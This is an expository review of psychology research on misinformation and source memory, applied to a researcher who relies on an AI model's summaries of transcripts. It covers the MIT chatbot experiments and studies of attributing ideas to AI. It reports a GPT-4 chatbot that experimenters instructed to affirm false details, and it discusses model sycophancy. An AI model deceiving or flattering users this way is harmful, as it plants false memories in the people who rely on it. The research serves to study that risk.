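*Explicit warnings reduce but do not eliminate the continued influence of misinformation* (2010) reports that retracted information often continues to affect people's reasoning even when they remember the retraction well. The researcher could therefore know in the spring that the model had seen only half of each transcript and still rely on its summaries.

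### Repetition

A model may repeat a claim many times in a week because the user keeps returning to the subject. Repetition makes false information more influential, and the number of people it comes from seems to matter little.

O'Donnell, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Experimental and meta-analytic evidence that source variability of misinformation does not increase...*, separated the effect of repetition from the effect of the number of sources. In their first experiment, 267 students watched 20 minutes of a television drama about a bank robbery and then read three interviews. Each false detail appeared in one interview or in all three, and the interviews came from either one witness or three. Accuracy on questions about those details was 56% after one mention and 46% after three. The number of witnesses made no reliable difference. A second experiment used filmed interviews with different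 actresses and again found no effect from adding witnesses. Repetition had a smaller effect than in the first experiment, and in one of the two comparisons the effect was not statistically significant.

They then pooled 19 results from 12 studies and found that repetition increased the effect by 0.38 standard deviations. In a smaller analysis, the number of sources made almost no difference to the effect.

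If these results carry over to models, reading the same claim from one model on three different days could affect the researcher's memory as much as reading it from three separate witnesses. She might also think that the claim has wide support. O'Donnell and colleagues describe experiments by Kimberlee Weaver and others in which people read opinions from named members of a group. When one member repeated an opinion, readers thought that more of the group shared it, although they could see that only one person had expressed it.

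Varying the medium of a suggestion may matter. In a study by Karen Mitchell and Maria Zaragoza, participants watched a police training film and were then given false suggestions about it either once or three times. People were more likely to misattribute a suggestion to the film after three exposures than after one, and errors increased further when the suggestions came in print, on audiotape and on video instead of in one medium. The researcher might likewise read a claim in a chat, hear it in a spoken answer and find it again in a written report. Mitchell and Zaragoza asked people where each detail came from, whereas O'Donnell and colleagues asked only which of two answers was right, which might explain why variety mattered in Mitchell and Zaragoza's study but not in the other.

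Experimenters have rarely used more than three repetitions, and O'Donnell and colleagues presented theirs within 10 to 20 minutes. They expect repetitions spread over a longer period to do more harm, since spacing generally helps people learn. But they note that nobody knows whether the effect keeps growing, levels off or reverses as repetitions increase.

Their participants' confidence was almost useless as a guide to whether they remembered misdescribed details correctly. People who felt surer were more often right about details that nobody had misdescribed. For the misdescribed details, accuracy in the first experiment was close to chance at every level of confidence, and in the second only the most confident answers did clearly better. This supports the prediction that the researcher won't be able to pick out her contaminated memories by how sure she feels.

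Repetition also makes statements seem truer, which psychologists call the *illusory truth effect*. In the usual experiment, people rate the truth of statements such as "Lithium is the lightest of all metals" and give higher ratings to those they have seen before. One explanation is that they forget where they first saw the statement and credit it to an independent source. *The Trajectory of Truth* (2021) points out that the effect should then grow over time, as people forget the source, but should shrink if it comes from familiarity or ease of reading. The study tested 567 people immediately and after a day, a week and a month. The effect shrank but was still present at a month.

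That result makes forgetting the source an unlikely main cause. It also has limited bearing on contamination, because someone can believe a statement more strongly without thinking they observed it. Long delays are less well studied. In *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect*, only 88 of 361 results came from delays longer than a day.

### Discussion and improvement

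People also take on false memories when they talk to another witness, which psychologists call *memory conformity*. Otgaar and colleagues describe three ways to study it. In the first, two participants see slightly different versions of a scene, believing they saw the same one, and then recall it together. In the second, an actor posing as a participant introduces errors into a group discussion. In the third, the experimenter tells participants what others said.

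Fiona Gabbert and colleagues used the first method in 2003. Pairs of people watched films of the same event from different angles, so each saw some details the other couldn't. After the pairs discussed the event, 71% of participants reported at least one detail they could have got only from their partner. The partners were accurately describing what they had seen. The researcher is in a similar position when a model gives her an accurate account of a run she hasn't opened. However, participants may have repeated some details because they trusted their partner, without believing they had seen those details themselves.

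After a group discussion, people can also mistake someone else's idea for their own. In 1989 Alan Brown and Dana Murphy had groups take turns naming examples of categories, such as sports. When people later tried to list only their own answers, fewer than a tenth of the items they gave belonged to someone else. In a study by Louisa-Jayne Stark and Timothy Perfect, groups thought of new uses for everyday objects, and participants then either pictured some of the ideas or tried to improve them. A week later, people were much more likely to claim someone else's idea as their own if they had tried to improve it, while picturing an idea made little difference.

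This finding is compatible with the suggestion that hard thinking might protect the researcher, because Stark and Perfect's participants were making a different judgment. They were deciding whether an idea was theirs or another person's, and remembering that they had worked on it wrongly suggested that it was theirs. When the researcher decides whether she read about a file check or only thought about it, remembering that she worked on it suggests that she only thought about it, which may be right. The same effort could therefore make her more likely to claim the model's hypothesis as her own but less likely to claim its evidence as something she observed. No study has tested both effects in the same people.

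### Asking for the source

In 1989 Stephen Lindsay and Marcia Johnson varied only the question at the end of a misinformation experiment. Some participants answered yes or no when asked whether an item had appeared in a picture they had seen. Others were asked whether it came from the picture, a text they read afterwards, both or neither. The misleading text caused errors in the first group but not in the second. People apparently had the information they needed to identify the source, but the yes-or-no question hadn't prompted them to use it.

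This is the most encouraging result in the field for the researcher, but participants had little time to forget either source, because the text came immediately after the picture and the test soon followed. Maria Zaragoza and Sean Lane later ran a series of experiments that also asked people about sources. According to Loftus, they concluded that people do sometimes come to remember seeing things that were only suggested to them, though this is not inevitable.

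People find it harder to tell where a memory came from when the possible sources are similar. In a 1990 experiment, Lindsay told participants truthfully that nothing in the text they had read was a correct answer on the test. Anyone who still gave an answer from the text must have failed to recognise its source. Participants rarely gave such answers if they had read the misleading text just before the test, in different circumstances from the event. They gave them more often if they had seen the event and read the text two days earlier, in similar circumstances. A researcher who reads transcripts and summaries in the same window during the same week is closer to the second group.

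It may also be too late to ask people where a detail came from once they have chosen an answer. After the memory test in one experiment, Loftus, Miller and Burns explained the study's purpose to participants and asked which sign they had seen and which the questionnaire had mentioned. Of the 17 misled people who had chosen the wrong sign, only two got both answers right. The sample is tiny, and some of the 17 may never have noticed the original sign. But someone who has already written "we observed" about a detail from a model's summary may have similar trouble identifying its source.

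### Warnings

People resist misinformation better if they are warned before they encounter it, probably because they then read more critically. Higham et al. (2017) describe these early warnings as very effective and the evidence on later warnings as more mixed. In a 1982 study, warning participants that an inexperienced police cadet had written a report helped only if the warning came before they read it.

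In *How to protect eyewitness memory against the misinformation effect*, Blank and Launay (2014) pooled 25 papers on warnings given after the misinformation, just before the test. Without a warning, the odds of remembering the original detail (the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong) were 3.40 times as high for people who had not been misled as for people who had. With a warning, this odds ratio was 1.47.

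Blank and Launay describe the fall in the odds ratio from 3.40 to 1.47 as a reduction to 43% of the original effect, dividing the second ratio by the first. That understates how well the warnings worked on this measure. An odds ratio of 1 means no effect, so even a perfect warning would have left 29% by their calculation. On a logarithmic scale, where a ratio of 1 becomes zero, about 31% of the effect remained. On their other measure, how often people accepted the false detail, the ratio fell from 4.84 to 2.10, which leaves 47% on the logarithmic scale.

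For example, if 80% of people who were not misled remember a detail, an odds ratio of 3.40 implies that about 54% of misled people remember it. With a warning, about 73% do.

Warnings that explained why the experimenters had included misinformation worked best, but only three papers tested them. More specific warnings were not reliably better than a statement that the account might contain errors, which is roughly equivalent to a notice that "AI can make mistakes". Most of the papers tested memory within 15 minutes of the misinformation. Only four included a delay of a week, and one included a delay of five weeks.

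Late warnings may not work against repeated claims. Loftus describes a 2003 study by Deborah Eakin and colleagues in which an immediate warning helped people resist false details that were hard to bring to mind. It did not help with details that came to mind easily, as they do after repeated presentation. It made no difference whether the warning was general or identified the misleading item. If the researcher has heard a claim all week, a late warning may not help her much.

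Catching the model in an obvious mistake may not help either. An influential 1979 experiment suggested that people who spot one blatant error become more resistant to subtler errors from the same source. O'Donnell and Chan (2025) repeated the experiment in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, and Loftus (2025) reports in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?* that they found no such protection.

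### Recalling the event first

In 2009 Jason Chan, Ayanna Thomas and John Bulevich found that recalling an event before hearing someone else's account of it could make people more likely to report false details from that account, a result known as *retrieval-enhanced suggestibility*. As *Telling a good story* explains, participants in this design watch a video, and some of them take a memory test on it. Everyone then receives an account containing false details and takes a final test. One explanation for the result is that the first test draws attention to certain details, so people learn the false versions better when they meet them.

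Later work has found that an early test does not always make people more susceptible to misinformation. Thomas, Bulevich and Chan (2010) found that a warning about the misleading account could remove the disadvantage of early testing. Thomas, Gordon and colleagues (2017), in *The effect of testing can increase or decrease misinformation susceptibility*, report that an early test can even reduce errors, depending on the time between the misinformation and the final test. Across the studies pooled in *What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us*, testing people before the misinformation had no significant effect in either direction.

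The researcher therefore has little reason to avoid recalling a run before she asks the model about it, but recall alone probably won't protect her. People in these experiments no longer had their first answers when they took the final test, but she can write hers down and compare them with the model's version later.

### From the same session to months later

Two processes pull in opposite directions over time. People forget more of what they were told, and they lose the source of what they still remember. The risk of contamination depends on both:

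chance of contamination = chance of remembering the claim × chance of misattributing it if remembered

Suppose, using invented figures, that the researcher remembers 95% of the model's claims on the same afternoon and misattributes 10% of those, so about 10% of all the claims are contaminated. After a week, she might remember 70% and misattribute 40% of them, which gives 28%. After six months, she might remember only 15% and misattribute 70% of them, which gives about 10%. On these figures, the risk peaks while she is writing up, though the real peak could come earlier or later. Each time the model repeats a claim, it refreshes her memory of the claim but not of the transcript.

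No experiment has followed people through all these stages. The table lists measured results, and its last column is extrapolated from them to a week or more of work with a model.

| Time since the misinformation | Measured with human or written sources | Extrapolated to conversations with a model |
|---|---|---|
| Same session | After 20 minutes, 41% of misled students chose the right sign, against 75% of the others (Loftus, Miller and Burns). Asking for the source removed the error in Lindsay and Johnson's experiment. | She may accept a false summary of a run she has read, but can often still say that the model told her. |
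| One or two days | Lindsay's participants repeated details from a text they knew to be wrong when it resembled the event. | She starts to confuse transcripts with summaries, especially if she read both in one window. |
| One week | Early misinformation about a road sign had largely faded. People claimed ideas they had improved as their own (Stark and Perfect). | Claims the model made once may fade, while those it repeated all week stay easy to recall and lose their source. |
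| A month or more | Repeated statements still seemed slightly truer. A source with low credibility had as much influence as a credible one (Underwood and Pezdek). | She has forgotten most passing remarks. Claims she still remembers may have outlived her reasons for doubting them. |

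## Experiments on false memories after talking with a chatbot

Two experiments have tested whether a conversation with a language model can give people false memories of something they saw or read. A group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) ran both, with Elizabeth Loftus as a co-author. *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories* (Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2024) reported the earlier one, which appears to be the first of its kind. In the most similar study before it, a social robot gave people wrong words before a memory test, and 77% of those words later appeared as errors in what people remembered.

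### A robbery and a police chatbot

Chan and colleagues recruited 200 people online and showed them a silent, two-and-a-half-minute security video of an armed robbery in a supermarket, which they could not pause. Everyone then played Pac-Man for a few minutes. A control group of 50 answered no questions at this stage. The other 150 each answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of which contained a false detail. One was whether there was a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had come on foot.

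All 150 people answered the same questions in one of three formats. Fifty filled in an online survey. Fifty typed their answers to a "police chatbot" that followed a fixed script and moved on to the next question whatever they wrote. The last 50 talked to a chatbot that ran on GPT-4 and commented on their answers.

Chan and colleagues instructed the GPT-4 chatbot to treat the false details as established. If someone accepted one, the chatbot called the answer consistent with the evidence and usually elaborated on it. If someone rejected one, it replied that the answer didn't fit the evidence or what most people had said. For example, one participant wasn't sure that any of the robbers had a tattoo. The chatbot said this didn't match its records but that a tattoo would have been easy to miss. The participant later reported having seen one.

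After another short break, everyone answered 25 new questions on a seven-point scale from "definitely no" to "definitely yes". Five of the questions, such as "Did you see the robbers arrive by car?", were about the false details. Chan and colleagues counted any answer to these on the "yes" side as a false memory. A week later, 194 of the 200 people answered the same questions again.

| Group | False details accepted at once | False details accepted after a week | Lead over control at once | Lead over control after a week |
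|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control (no questioning) | 10.8% | 20.4% | | |
| Survey | 21.6% | 29.2% | 10.8 points | 8.8 points |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% | 16.0 points | 8.0 points |
| GPT-4 chatbot | 36.4% | 36.8% | 25.6 points | 16.4 points |

People in the GPT-4 group accepted an average of 1.82 of the five false details, or 36.4%. The paper sometimes describes this as 36.4% of users being misled, which understates how many people the chatbot affected. Given the average and the spread of scores in that group, at least two thirds of its members must have accepted one or more false details. Because 36.4% is an average over five details, it also doesn't show how many people accepted each one. The Deccan Herald column *AI doesn't just lie, it can make you believe it* reported that about a third of the misled participants remembered the robbers arriving by car, but the actual share could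 have been quite different.

On the day of the experiment, the GPT-4 group accepted reliably more false details than any other group. The scripted chatbot had no reliably greater effect than the survey, so there is no clear sign that the chat window made the questions more misleading. The GPT-4 chatbot's replies probably caused the difference. "When you give people feedback about their answers, you're going to affect them," Loftus says in The Atlantic's *Chatbots Are Primed to Warp Reality*. Chan and colleagues cite a 2001 study of witness interviews in which confirming people's answers also increased false memories.

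However, besides confirming or rejecting an answer, the replies repeated the false detail and added to it, and repetition alone makes misinformation more influential. The experiment can't separate these causes. It also didn't include a human interviewer who gave the same replies, so it doesn't show that a chatbot misleads people more than a person would.

### The week afterwards

Chan and colleagues report that the GPT-4 group's false memories stayed constant over the week, and suggest that false memories from chatbots may be unusually stable. The control group's results are a reason to doubt this. Its 50 members had never seen the misleading questions, but their false memories nearly doubled in a week. They had presumably forgotten much of the video, and the follow-up questionnaire had introduced the idea of a car and a tattoo.

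The GPT-4 group had the same week to forget and answered the same questionnaire. In the control group, the share of false details accepted rose over the week by about a tenth of the share not accepted on the first day. A proportional rise in the GPT-4 group would have been from 36.4% to about 43%, but the group ended the week at 36.8%. Perhaps the chatbot's influence faded while ordinary forgetting added about as many new errors. Or perhaps the people most prone to such errors had already made them on the first day. The averages fit both explanations, and they don't show whether people kept the same false memories or lost some and gained others.

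Chan and colleagues also tested each group's change separately. Finding a reliable rise in one group but not in another doesn't show that the two groups changed by different amounts, especially with about 50 people in each.

After a week, only the GPT-4 group and the control group differed reliably. The GPT-4 group's lead over the survey group had shrunk from 14.8 points to 7.6, a lead that could be due to chance. The study is good evidence that a misleading chatbot can do more harm on the same day than misleading written questions, but weak evidence that the extra harm lasts.

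A rough comparison with the wider misinformation literature also suggests that the chatbot's effect was unusually large at first and ordinary after a week, though the measures aren't identical. The average effect in the meta-analysis of 480 studies was 0.735 standard deviations. On the first day of Chan and colleagues' study, the survey group differed from the control group by about 0.6 standard deviations, and the GPT-4 group differed from the control group by about 1.2. A week later, the GPT-4 group's difference had fallen to about 0.7.

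The paper's confidence scores depend partly on how many false memories each group had. On a scale from 0 to 3, the GPT-4 group's confidence in its false memories averaged 1.02 on the first day, about twice the control group's 0.475. After a week the averages were 1.12 and 0.68. Chan and colleagues calculated confidence from the same answers they used to count false memories. The weakest "yes" scored 1 and "definitely yes" scored 3, so an average below 1 must include zeros for answers that were not false memories. A group with more false memories would therefore tend to score higher on confidence even if its members held each false memory no more firmly than anyone else. Confidence in true memories was about the same in every group.

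The researchers predicted that age, gender and education would affect how easily people were misled, but none of them clearly did. Of the other traits and ratings they examined, three predicted more false memories: greater experience with AI, less experience with chatbots, and an interest in crime investigations. The findings about experience are hard to interpret because people who know AI well usually know chatbots too, and a statistical model can give two closely related traits opposite effects. How trustworthy people found the AI made no clear difference. If that holds up, a researcher can't count on distrusting models in general to protect her memory.

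### An article, a summary and a discussion

The later experiment is closer to research work because people read a text instead of watching a video. Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues (2025), in *Slip Through the Chat*, gave 180 people one of three articles, about elections in Thailand, drug development or shoplifting in the UK. After a short unrelated task, they divided the participants into five groups of 36:

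- a control group did nothing further with the article;
- two groups read an AI-generated summary of it, either an honest one or one that mixed in false points;
- two groups discussed it with a chatbot running on GPT-4o, which either presented the facts correctly or worked false points into the discussion.

Everyone then saw 15 points, ten from the article and five false, and said whether each had appeared there. They could answer yes, no or unsure, and they rated their confidence in each answer.

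This experiment comes closer than any other chatbot experiment to testing evidence contamination. A participant who answers "yes" to a false point is saying that it was in the original material, when only the model supplied it.

In *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation by injecting slight misinformation*, Hedrih (2026) reports that people who talked to the misleading chatbot accepted the most false points and recognised the fewest real ones. An unsigned blog post about the study, *Still Using Gemini to Read Papers*, puts their false memories at 2.92 times the control group's. That ratio doesn't show how common the errors were, since it could mean 5% in the control group and 15% in the chatbot group, or 20% and 58%.

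The blog post also describes how the chatbot introduced a false point into a discussion of shop security. The chatbot mentioned rumours that government security grants for small shops were a pretext for surveillance, then asked the participant about balancing security and privacy. Misleading questions to witnesses work in much the same way. To answer, the participant has to think about the surveillance claim but not about where it came from. The claim also adds to the article rather than contradicting it, so a participant who remembers the article well has less reason to object.

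The experiment found no reliable harm from the misleading summary. Hedrih reports that people who read it accepted slightly more false points than the control and honest groups, but that the difference was small enough to be chance. The abstract says the summary "increased false memory occurrence", which is compatible with Hedrih's account because the abstract uses the word "significantly" only for the chatbot.

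Misleading summaries may still harm memory, and a small effect is more likely than none. With 36 people in each group, an experiment like this would usually detect an effect as large as the average in the misinformation literature, but it would miss an effect half that size about two times in three. Misleading text has also harmed people's memories in many earlier experiments, including the survey group in Chan and colleagues' study.

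### Summary against conversation

The misleading chatbot distorted memory more than the misleading summary did. An MIT Media Lab overview of the group's work describes the difference as significant. This supports the least certain of the four predictions drawn from theories of memory, that talking with a model causes more source confusion than reading a summary.

It is less clear why the conversation was worse. A discussion can return to the same false point several times, and people have to think about the chatbot's claims to reply. A summary also repeats the article's real points, which may refresh people's memory of them, while a discussion may leave most of them out. That could help explain why people who talked to the misleading chatbot recognised the fewest real points.

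The researcher may not need to know which part of a conversation causes the false memories. Her own conversations also involve repetition, replies and digressions, so the comparison gives her some reason to prefer a written summary to a discussion. The cause would matter more to someone designing a better tool, which could avoid restating claims if repetition is responsible, or ask fewer questions if the problem is having to reply.

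Hedrih reports no increase in false memories among people who talked to the honest chatbot, and they were more confident about the article's real points than people who talked to the misleading one. Discussing a text with an AI model therefore doesn't seem to give people false memories when what the model says is accurate.

But the test couldn't detect contamination by true statements. If a participant skimmed past a point in the article, learned it from the honest chatbot, and then answered that it had been in the article, the test would record a correct memory, even though the participant hadn't learned the point from the article. The test also couldn't detect double counting.

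People who talked to the misleading chatbot were also less confident in their memories than the other groups that had used an AI. The robbery experiment found nearly the opposite, although the two studies measured confidence differently. Lower confidence could help a researcher if it made her reopen her sources. However, people were also less sure about points that had been in the article, so she couldn't tell from doubt alone which memories to check.

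### Replications and later work

No independent team appears to have repeated either experiment. Some of the same people worked on both, so the same habits of design or analysis could have affected both. In *The history of an idea*, Loftus, Sutton and colleagues (2025) discuss the robbery experiment alongside research on doctored photographs and deepfakes (realistic fake videos of people). They note that scientists had feared deepfakes would be especially powerful, but that they may be no better at creating false memories than a convincing story or photograph.

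The MIT Media Lab makes the much bolder claim that AI systems have an "unprecedented capacity to shape and distort human memory". Its experiments don't support "unprecedented". To test that, the group would have needed people or older technology to deliver the same false content. Another of its studies found that AI-generated videos made from AI-edited images roughly doubled false memories compared with unedited images. This showed that altered pictures can mislead people, which psychologists had already found with photographs altered by other means.

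Chatbots are not normally instructed to mislead anyone, and a small experiment in Hong Kong came closer to ordinary use. In *Tell Me What I Missed*, Zhou, Gong and colleagues (2026) showed 28 people a 36-second security video of an apparent robbery in a convenience store. People collapsed and a yellow liquid spilled, but no weapon was clearly visible, which made the video hard to interpret. Fifteen minutes later, the participants used GPT-4 to help them write a witness statement. Thirteen used the ordinary version, and the other 15 used a version with instructions based on a guide to questioning eyewitnesses. This version asked open questions, such as what colour a vehicle was, and avoided suggesting an answer.

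An hour later, both groups answered 50 questions about the video. The average scores were almost identical, at 24.23 for ordinary GPT-4 and 24.20 for the guided version, but with so few people, the experiment could easily have missed a real difference of two or three points. The test was also very hard. Randomly answering yes or no to every question would get 25 right on average, although participants could also answer "unsure", which lowers the expected score. Everyone used GPT-4, so the results don't show whether writing with it helped or harmed people's memories.

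Zhou and colleagues did find some differences in how people judged their own memories. In the guided group, people who felt they understood the event more clearly remembered more. In the ordinary group, that feeling had no reliable connection with accuracy, but people who had it rated GPT-4's output as more accurate. If these patterns are real, open questions might help people judge their own memories, while unguided help might lead them to trust a model because they trust their own understanding. However, the researchers looked for connections among many measures in two very small groups, and such a search often turns up a few by chance.

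Some participants wrote their own statements and asked GPT-4 only to improve the language or structure, while others submitted statements that GPT-4 had written entirely. Someone who saw only the finished statements could have trouble telling which details came from the witness. A reader of the researcher's draft could have the same trouble.

### How far the results apply to research

The most obvious difference from these experiments is that nobody has instructed the researcher's model to mislead her. It can still make errors, but it has no list of false claims to defend.

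Chan and colleagues compare their chatbot's praise for wrong answers with *sycophancy*, the tendency of models to agree with users whether or not they are right. The comparison fits people who accepted the car and then read that they were correct, but not the participant who doubted the tattoo, because a sycophantic chatbot would have agreed that there wasn't one. Sycophancy could therefore lead the researcher's model to present her wrong guess as a finding, but it could also lead the model to abandon a false claim as soon as she questioned it.

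Other features of the robbery experiment match the researcher's situation more closely. The chatbot played a police interviewer and referred to records the participants hadn't seen, which gave them a reason to defer to it. The researcher has a better reason to defer to her assistant, because it has actually processed all 40 transcripts.

The sessions with the GPT-4 chatbot lasted 10 to 20 minutes. Over a week of conversation, a model has many more opportunities to repeat a claim, and the researcher has longer to forget where she heard it. She also has more time to catch the model's mistakes and learn what it is bad at. It is unknown which of these effects matters more, and the experiments can't be used to estimate it.

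Participants were not experts, and the articles had no particular personal relevance for them. Someone who knows how coding agents behave should be quicker to reject an implausible claim about one. Expertise may help less against plausible false claims, because they fit what the expert already knows. In the robbery experiment, people with more interest in crime investigations formed more false memories. Interest isn't the same as expertise, but the result doesn't support the idea that caring about a subject protects someone's memory of it.

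The participants had also watched the whole video or read the whole article before the chatbot misled them, so none of these experiments tested false claims about material that people had never seen. The results therefore apply more closely to the model's false description of run 5, which the researcher has read, than to run 22, which she never opened.

Participants in the robbery experiment could not rewatch the video, whereas the researcher can reopen a transcript. None of the experiments measured what people would have checked if they had been able to, or whether a false memory changed any later conclusion.

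The number of false memories also depends on how many false claims a person hears. Suppose the researcher's model makes 200 statements about her transcripts in a week and four are false. If it raised her acceptance of false claims by 16.4 percentage points, as the GPT-4 chatbot did after a week, she would form fewer than one extra false memory on average. The number could be lower because her model isn't meant to mislead her, or higher because it repeats its claims for days. She could also misremember any of the 196 true statements as something she read for herself, which neither MIT experiment would have counted as an error.

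## Experiments on remembering what came from an AI

Asking people where an item came from reveals source mistakes about true statements, which the MIT experiments missed. Zindulka and colleagues asked this about ideas and sentences that people had produced a week earlier, with or without a chatbot. Metzger, Bühler and colleagues (2026), in *Who—or What—Told You?*, asked it about trivia that people had just read on websites with AI or human authors. These experiments test whether people can tell their own work from an AI's, or one kind of website from another, but not whether they can tell a document from a model's summary of it.

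### Forty ideas, a week later

Zindulka and colleagues gave 184 participants eight problems each, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans. Participants answered each problem with five ideas of one to three words, working alone on half the problems and with a chatbot on the other half. They then wrote a sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again alternating between working alone and using the chatbot. Each idea and each sentence could therefore be the person's own or the chatbot's, which gives four combinations.

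To keep the two ways of working separate, the software locked the chatbot and blocked pasting when people worked alone. When they worked with the chatbot, they had to copy its text and could change it only by deleting parts.

About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 they had never seen. The short ideas did not reappear. For each solution they remembered working on, participants said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI support, then answered the same question about the sentence. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Only 18 people had guessed that the session would be about remembering their earlier work.

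| Source of the idea and sentence | Right about the idea | Right about the sentence | Confidence about the idea | Correlation of that confidence with accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own idea, own sentence | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 | .228 |
| AI idea, AI sentence | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 | .234 |
| Own idea, AI sentence | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 | about 0 |
| AI idea, own sentence | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 | −.094 |

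When people had written their own sentences about the chatbot's ideas, they claimed 62.3% of those ideas as their own, a higher error rate than the 50% expected from tossing a coin.

The paper also describes the drop shown in the table as 95% lower odds of being right. The odds were 92.4 to 7.6, or about 12.2, for work that was entirely the person's own. They were 37.7 to 62.3, or about 0.6, when the idea came from the AI and the sentence from the person, which is 5% of 12.2. People were right 59% less often, not 95% less often, which would have meant an accuracy of about 5%. The two percentages differ this much because odds grow very quickly as accuracy approaches 100%.

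People did better when the idea and the sentence had the same source. Zindulka and colleagues conclude that consistent ways of working support memory, but guessing could also produce this pattern. Participants were looking at the sentence when they answered, and someone who has forgotten where an idea came from may assume that whoever wrote the sentence also had the idea. That assumption is correct only when the idea and the sentence had the same source.

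Such guessing could account for the averages in the table. If people remembered the source of 37% of their ideas in every combination, and otherwise guessed 78% of the time that an idea came from the same source as the sentence, they would be right about 86% of the time in the consistent combinations and 51% in the mixed ones. This doesn't prove that people guessed this way, because two adjustable numbers can easily be made to fit two averages. But it shows that their memory need not have been any worse in the mixed combinations. If it wasn't, doing everything with an AI would make people's guesses right more often without helping them remember.

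The study also can't show how much of the confusion developed during the week, because participants took only one memory test, after seven days. The University of Bayreuth's press release, *Bayreuth Study Reveals Memory Gaps Regarding AI-Generated Content* (2026), says that accuracy "falls to 37.7%" by then, but some participants might have made the same mistakes on the first day.

### Confidence about the source

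People were almost as sure about the ideas they usually got wrong as about the ones they usually got right. An average of 80 suggests they felt fairly sure, but it doesn't mean they expected to be right 80% of the time, because the confidence scale ran from "very unsure" to "very sure".

High average confidence would matter less if people were surer when they were right. When the work was entirely their own, correct answers about the idea received 10.6 more points of confidence than wrong ones. When the idea came from the AI and the sentence was their own, the gap was only 0.8 points, which could be chance. The correlation between confidence and accuracy was −.094, meaning that surer answers were slightly more likely to be wrong. But this correlation pools everyone's answers, so it might be negative only because people who are confident in general had worse memories. The 0.8-point gap allows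 for differences between people in how confident they are. Both figures are close to zero, so confidence gave almost no help in telling right answers from wrong ones.

Confidence was a better guide to who had written the sentence. In every combination, participants rated their confidence between 5.5 and 11 points higher when they answered that question correctly than when they got it wrong. If this carries over to notes, the researcher can put some trust in her feeling that a phrase is the model's, but much less in her feeling that a finding came from the model.

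At the end of the session, participants estimated how many of their answers were right. On average they overestimated by 12% for ideas and 6% for sentences. The errors were modest because the total included the easier combinations and the 20 unfamiliar sentences. Someone can therefore judge her overall memory roughly correctly and still not know which of her memories are wrong. Participants who thought they had done well on the ideas had not reliably done better than others.

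### Separating memory from guesswork

Accuracy reflects both memory and luck, since a person who remembers nothing will still guess right some of the time. Psychologists separate the two with a *multinomial processing tree*, a diagram in which each branch represents an unobservable mental step, such as remembering a source or guessing it, with its own probability. Multiplying the probabilities along a path gives the chance that someone takes it, and adding the results for all paths that end in the same answer gives the chance of that answer. Researchers then look for the step probabilities that best reproduce people's answers.

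In the model that Zindulka and colleagues fitted, a person who recognised an idea had a .39 chance of remembering its source. Otherwise they guessed, choosing "AI" with a probability of .43 and "my own" with a probability of .57. Three things could therefore happen to an AI idea that someone recognised:

- They remembered that it came from the AI (.39).
- They forgot, but guessed "AI" and were right (.61 × .43 = .26).
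- They forgot, guessed "my own" and were wrong (.61 × .57 = .35).

On average, people claimed as their own about 35% of the AI ideas they recognised. They correctly credited the AI with the other 65%, but two-fifths of those correct answers were lucky guesses. The same pattern of guessing helped them with their own ideas, so they identified 74% of those correctly and credited the AI with the other 26%.

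The 35% doesn't show how badly people did with AI ideas they had written up themselves. The model uses one rate of guessing "my own", 57%, for all ideas, whoever wrote the sentence. At that rate, people would have claimed at most 57% of the AI ideas they had written up, even if they had remembered no sources, but they claimed 62.3%. They must have guessed "my own" more often when the sentence was theirs and less often when it was the chatbot's, where they claimed only 20.7% of the ideas.

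Zindulka and colleagues fitted separate statistical models for ideas and sentences because a joint model couldn't reproduce how strongly the two answers were linked. The separate models matched the average results well but still missed some of the links between answers, so the researchers advise treating the estimates as averages, not as probabilities for particular items.

The estimate that people recognised 86% of their ideas is also generous. It counts every "yes" to a real solution as recognition, although participants also said yes to 29% of the solutions they had never seen. Other models of this type assume that some of the correct yeses are lucky guesses too. Subtracting 29 from 86 suggests that people truly recognised about 57%. By the same reasoning, they remembered the source of about 59% of the ideas they truly recognised, rather than 39%. Forgetting the source would then be a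 smaller part of the problem, and forgetting the work itself a larger part. The 35% wouldn't change, because it describes people's answers rather than their memories.

People were especially likely to think they remembered a new solution if it addressed a problem they had worked on. They did so 39% of the time, although Zindulka and colleagues had made these solutions easy to reject by including invented names, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" for cleaning the oceans. A researcher who has spent a week on one set of transcripts might similarly think she remembers a plausible detail that neither she nor the model ever came across.

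For sentences, the model's estimate of the probability of remembering the source was .62. When people forgot, they guessed "AI" with a probability of .60. Some of this estimated memory may be inference from the text, because participants could see the sentence and 58% of them said that its style helped. Zindulka and colleagues reply that people in other studies could identify AI-generated text only 50% to 55% of the time, far below the 79% to 92% their own participants managed. That answers only part of the objection, because the other studies asked people to judge strangers' writing, and it is probably easier to tell a chatbot's sentence from one's own.

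When people forget where a statement came from, how they guess its source matters as much as how often they have to guess. *Source memory for advertisements*, which used the same type of model, found that people who had forgotten a statement's source were more likely to guess "advertisement" if the statement was hard to believe. A researcher who guessed this way would attribute an AI model's strange claims to the AI, but think its sensible ones came from the transcripts. She would then check the strange claims but mistake a false, plausible one for something she had read.

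### Forgetting the work itself

Using the chatbot also made people less likely to remember having worked on a solution. Zindulka and colleagues estimate that a typical participant would recognize work that was entirely their own 97.6% of the time, but only 87.9% of the time when both the idea and the sentence came from the AI. When participants had written their own sentence about an AI idea, the estimated recognition rate was 97.3%.

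People recognised and claimed as their own about 61% of the AI ideas they had written up themselves, and 18% of those the chatbot had written up. These figures are the chance of recognising a solution multiplied by the chance of then claiming the idea. Writing up an idea helped people remember it and also made it seem like their own.

Small studies have found that people remember less after working with AI, but these findings don't concern where people thought the information came from. *Human-AI Interactions and the Psychological Triad* (2025) describes an experiment by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues in which people who wrote with AI recalled less of what they had just written than people who wrote without it. Zindulka and colleagues note that the sample was small. The result is also unsurprising, because someone who pastes in a paragraph has not composed it. *ChatGPT acts as a “cognitive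 crutch” that weakens memory, new research suggests* (Dolan, 2026), a news report, describes another experiment in which students who studied with AI help tended to remember less of the material weeks later.

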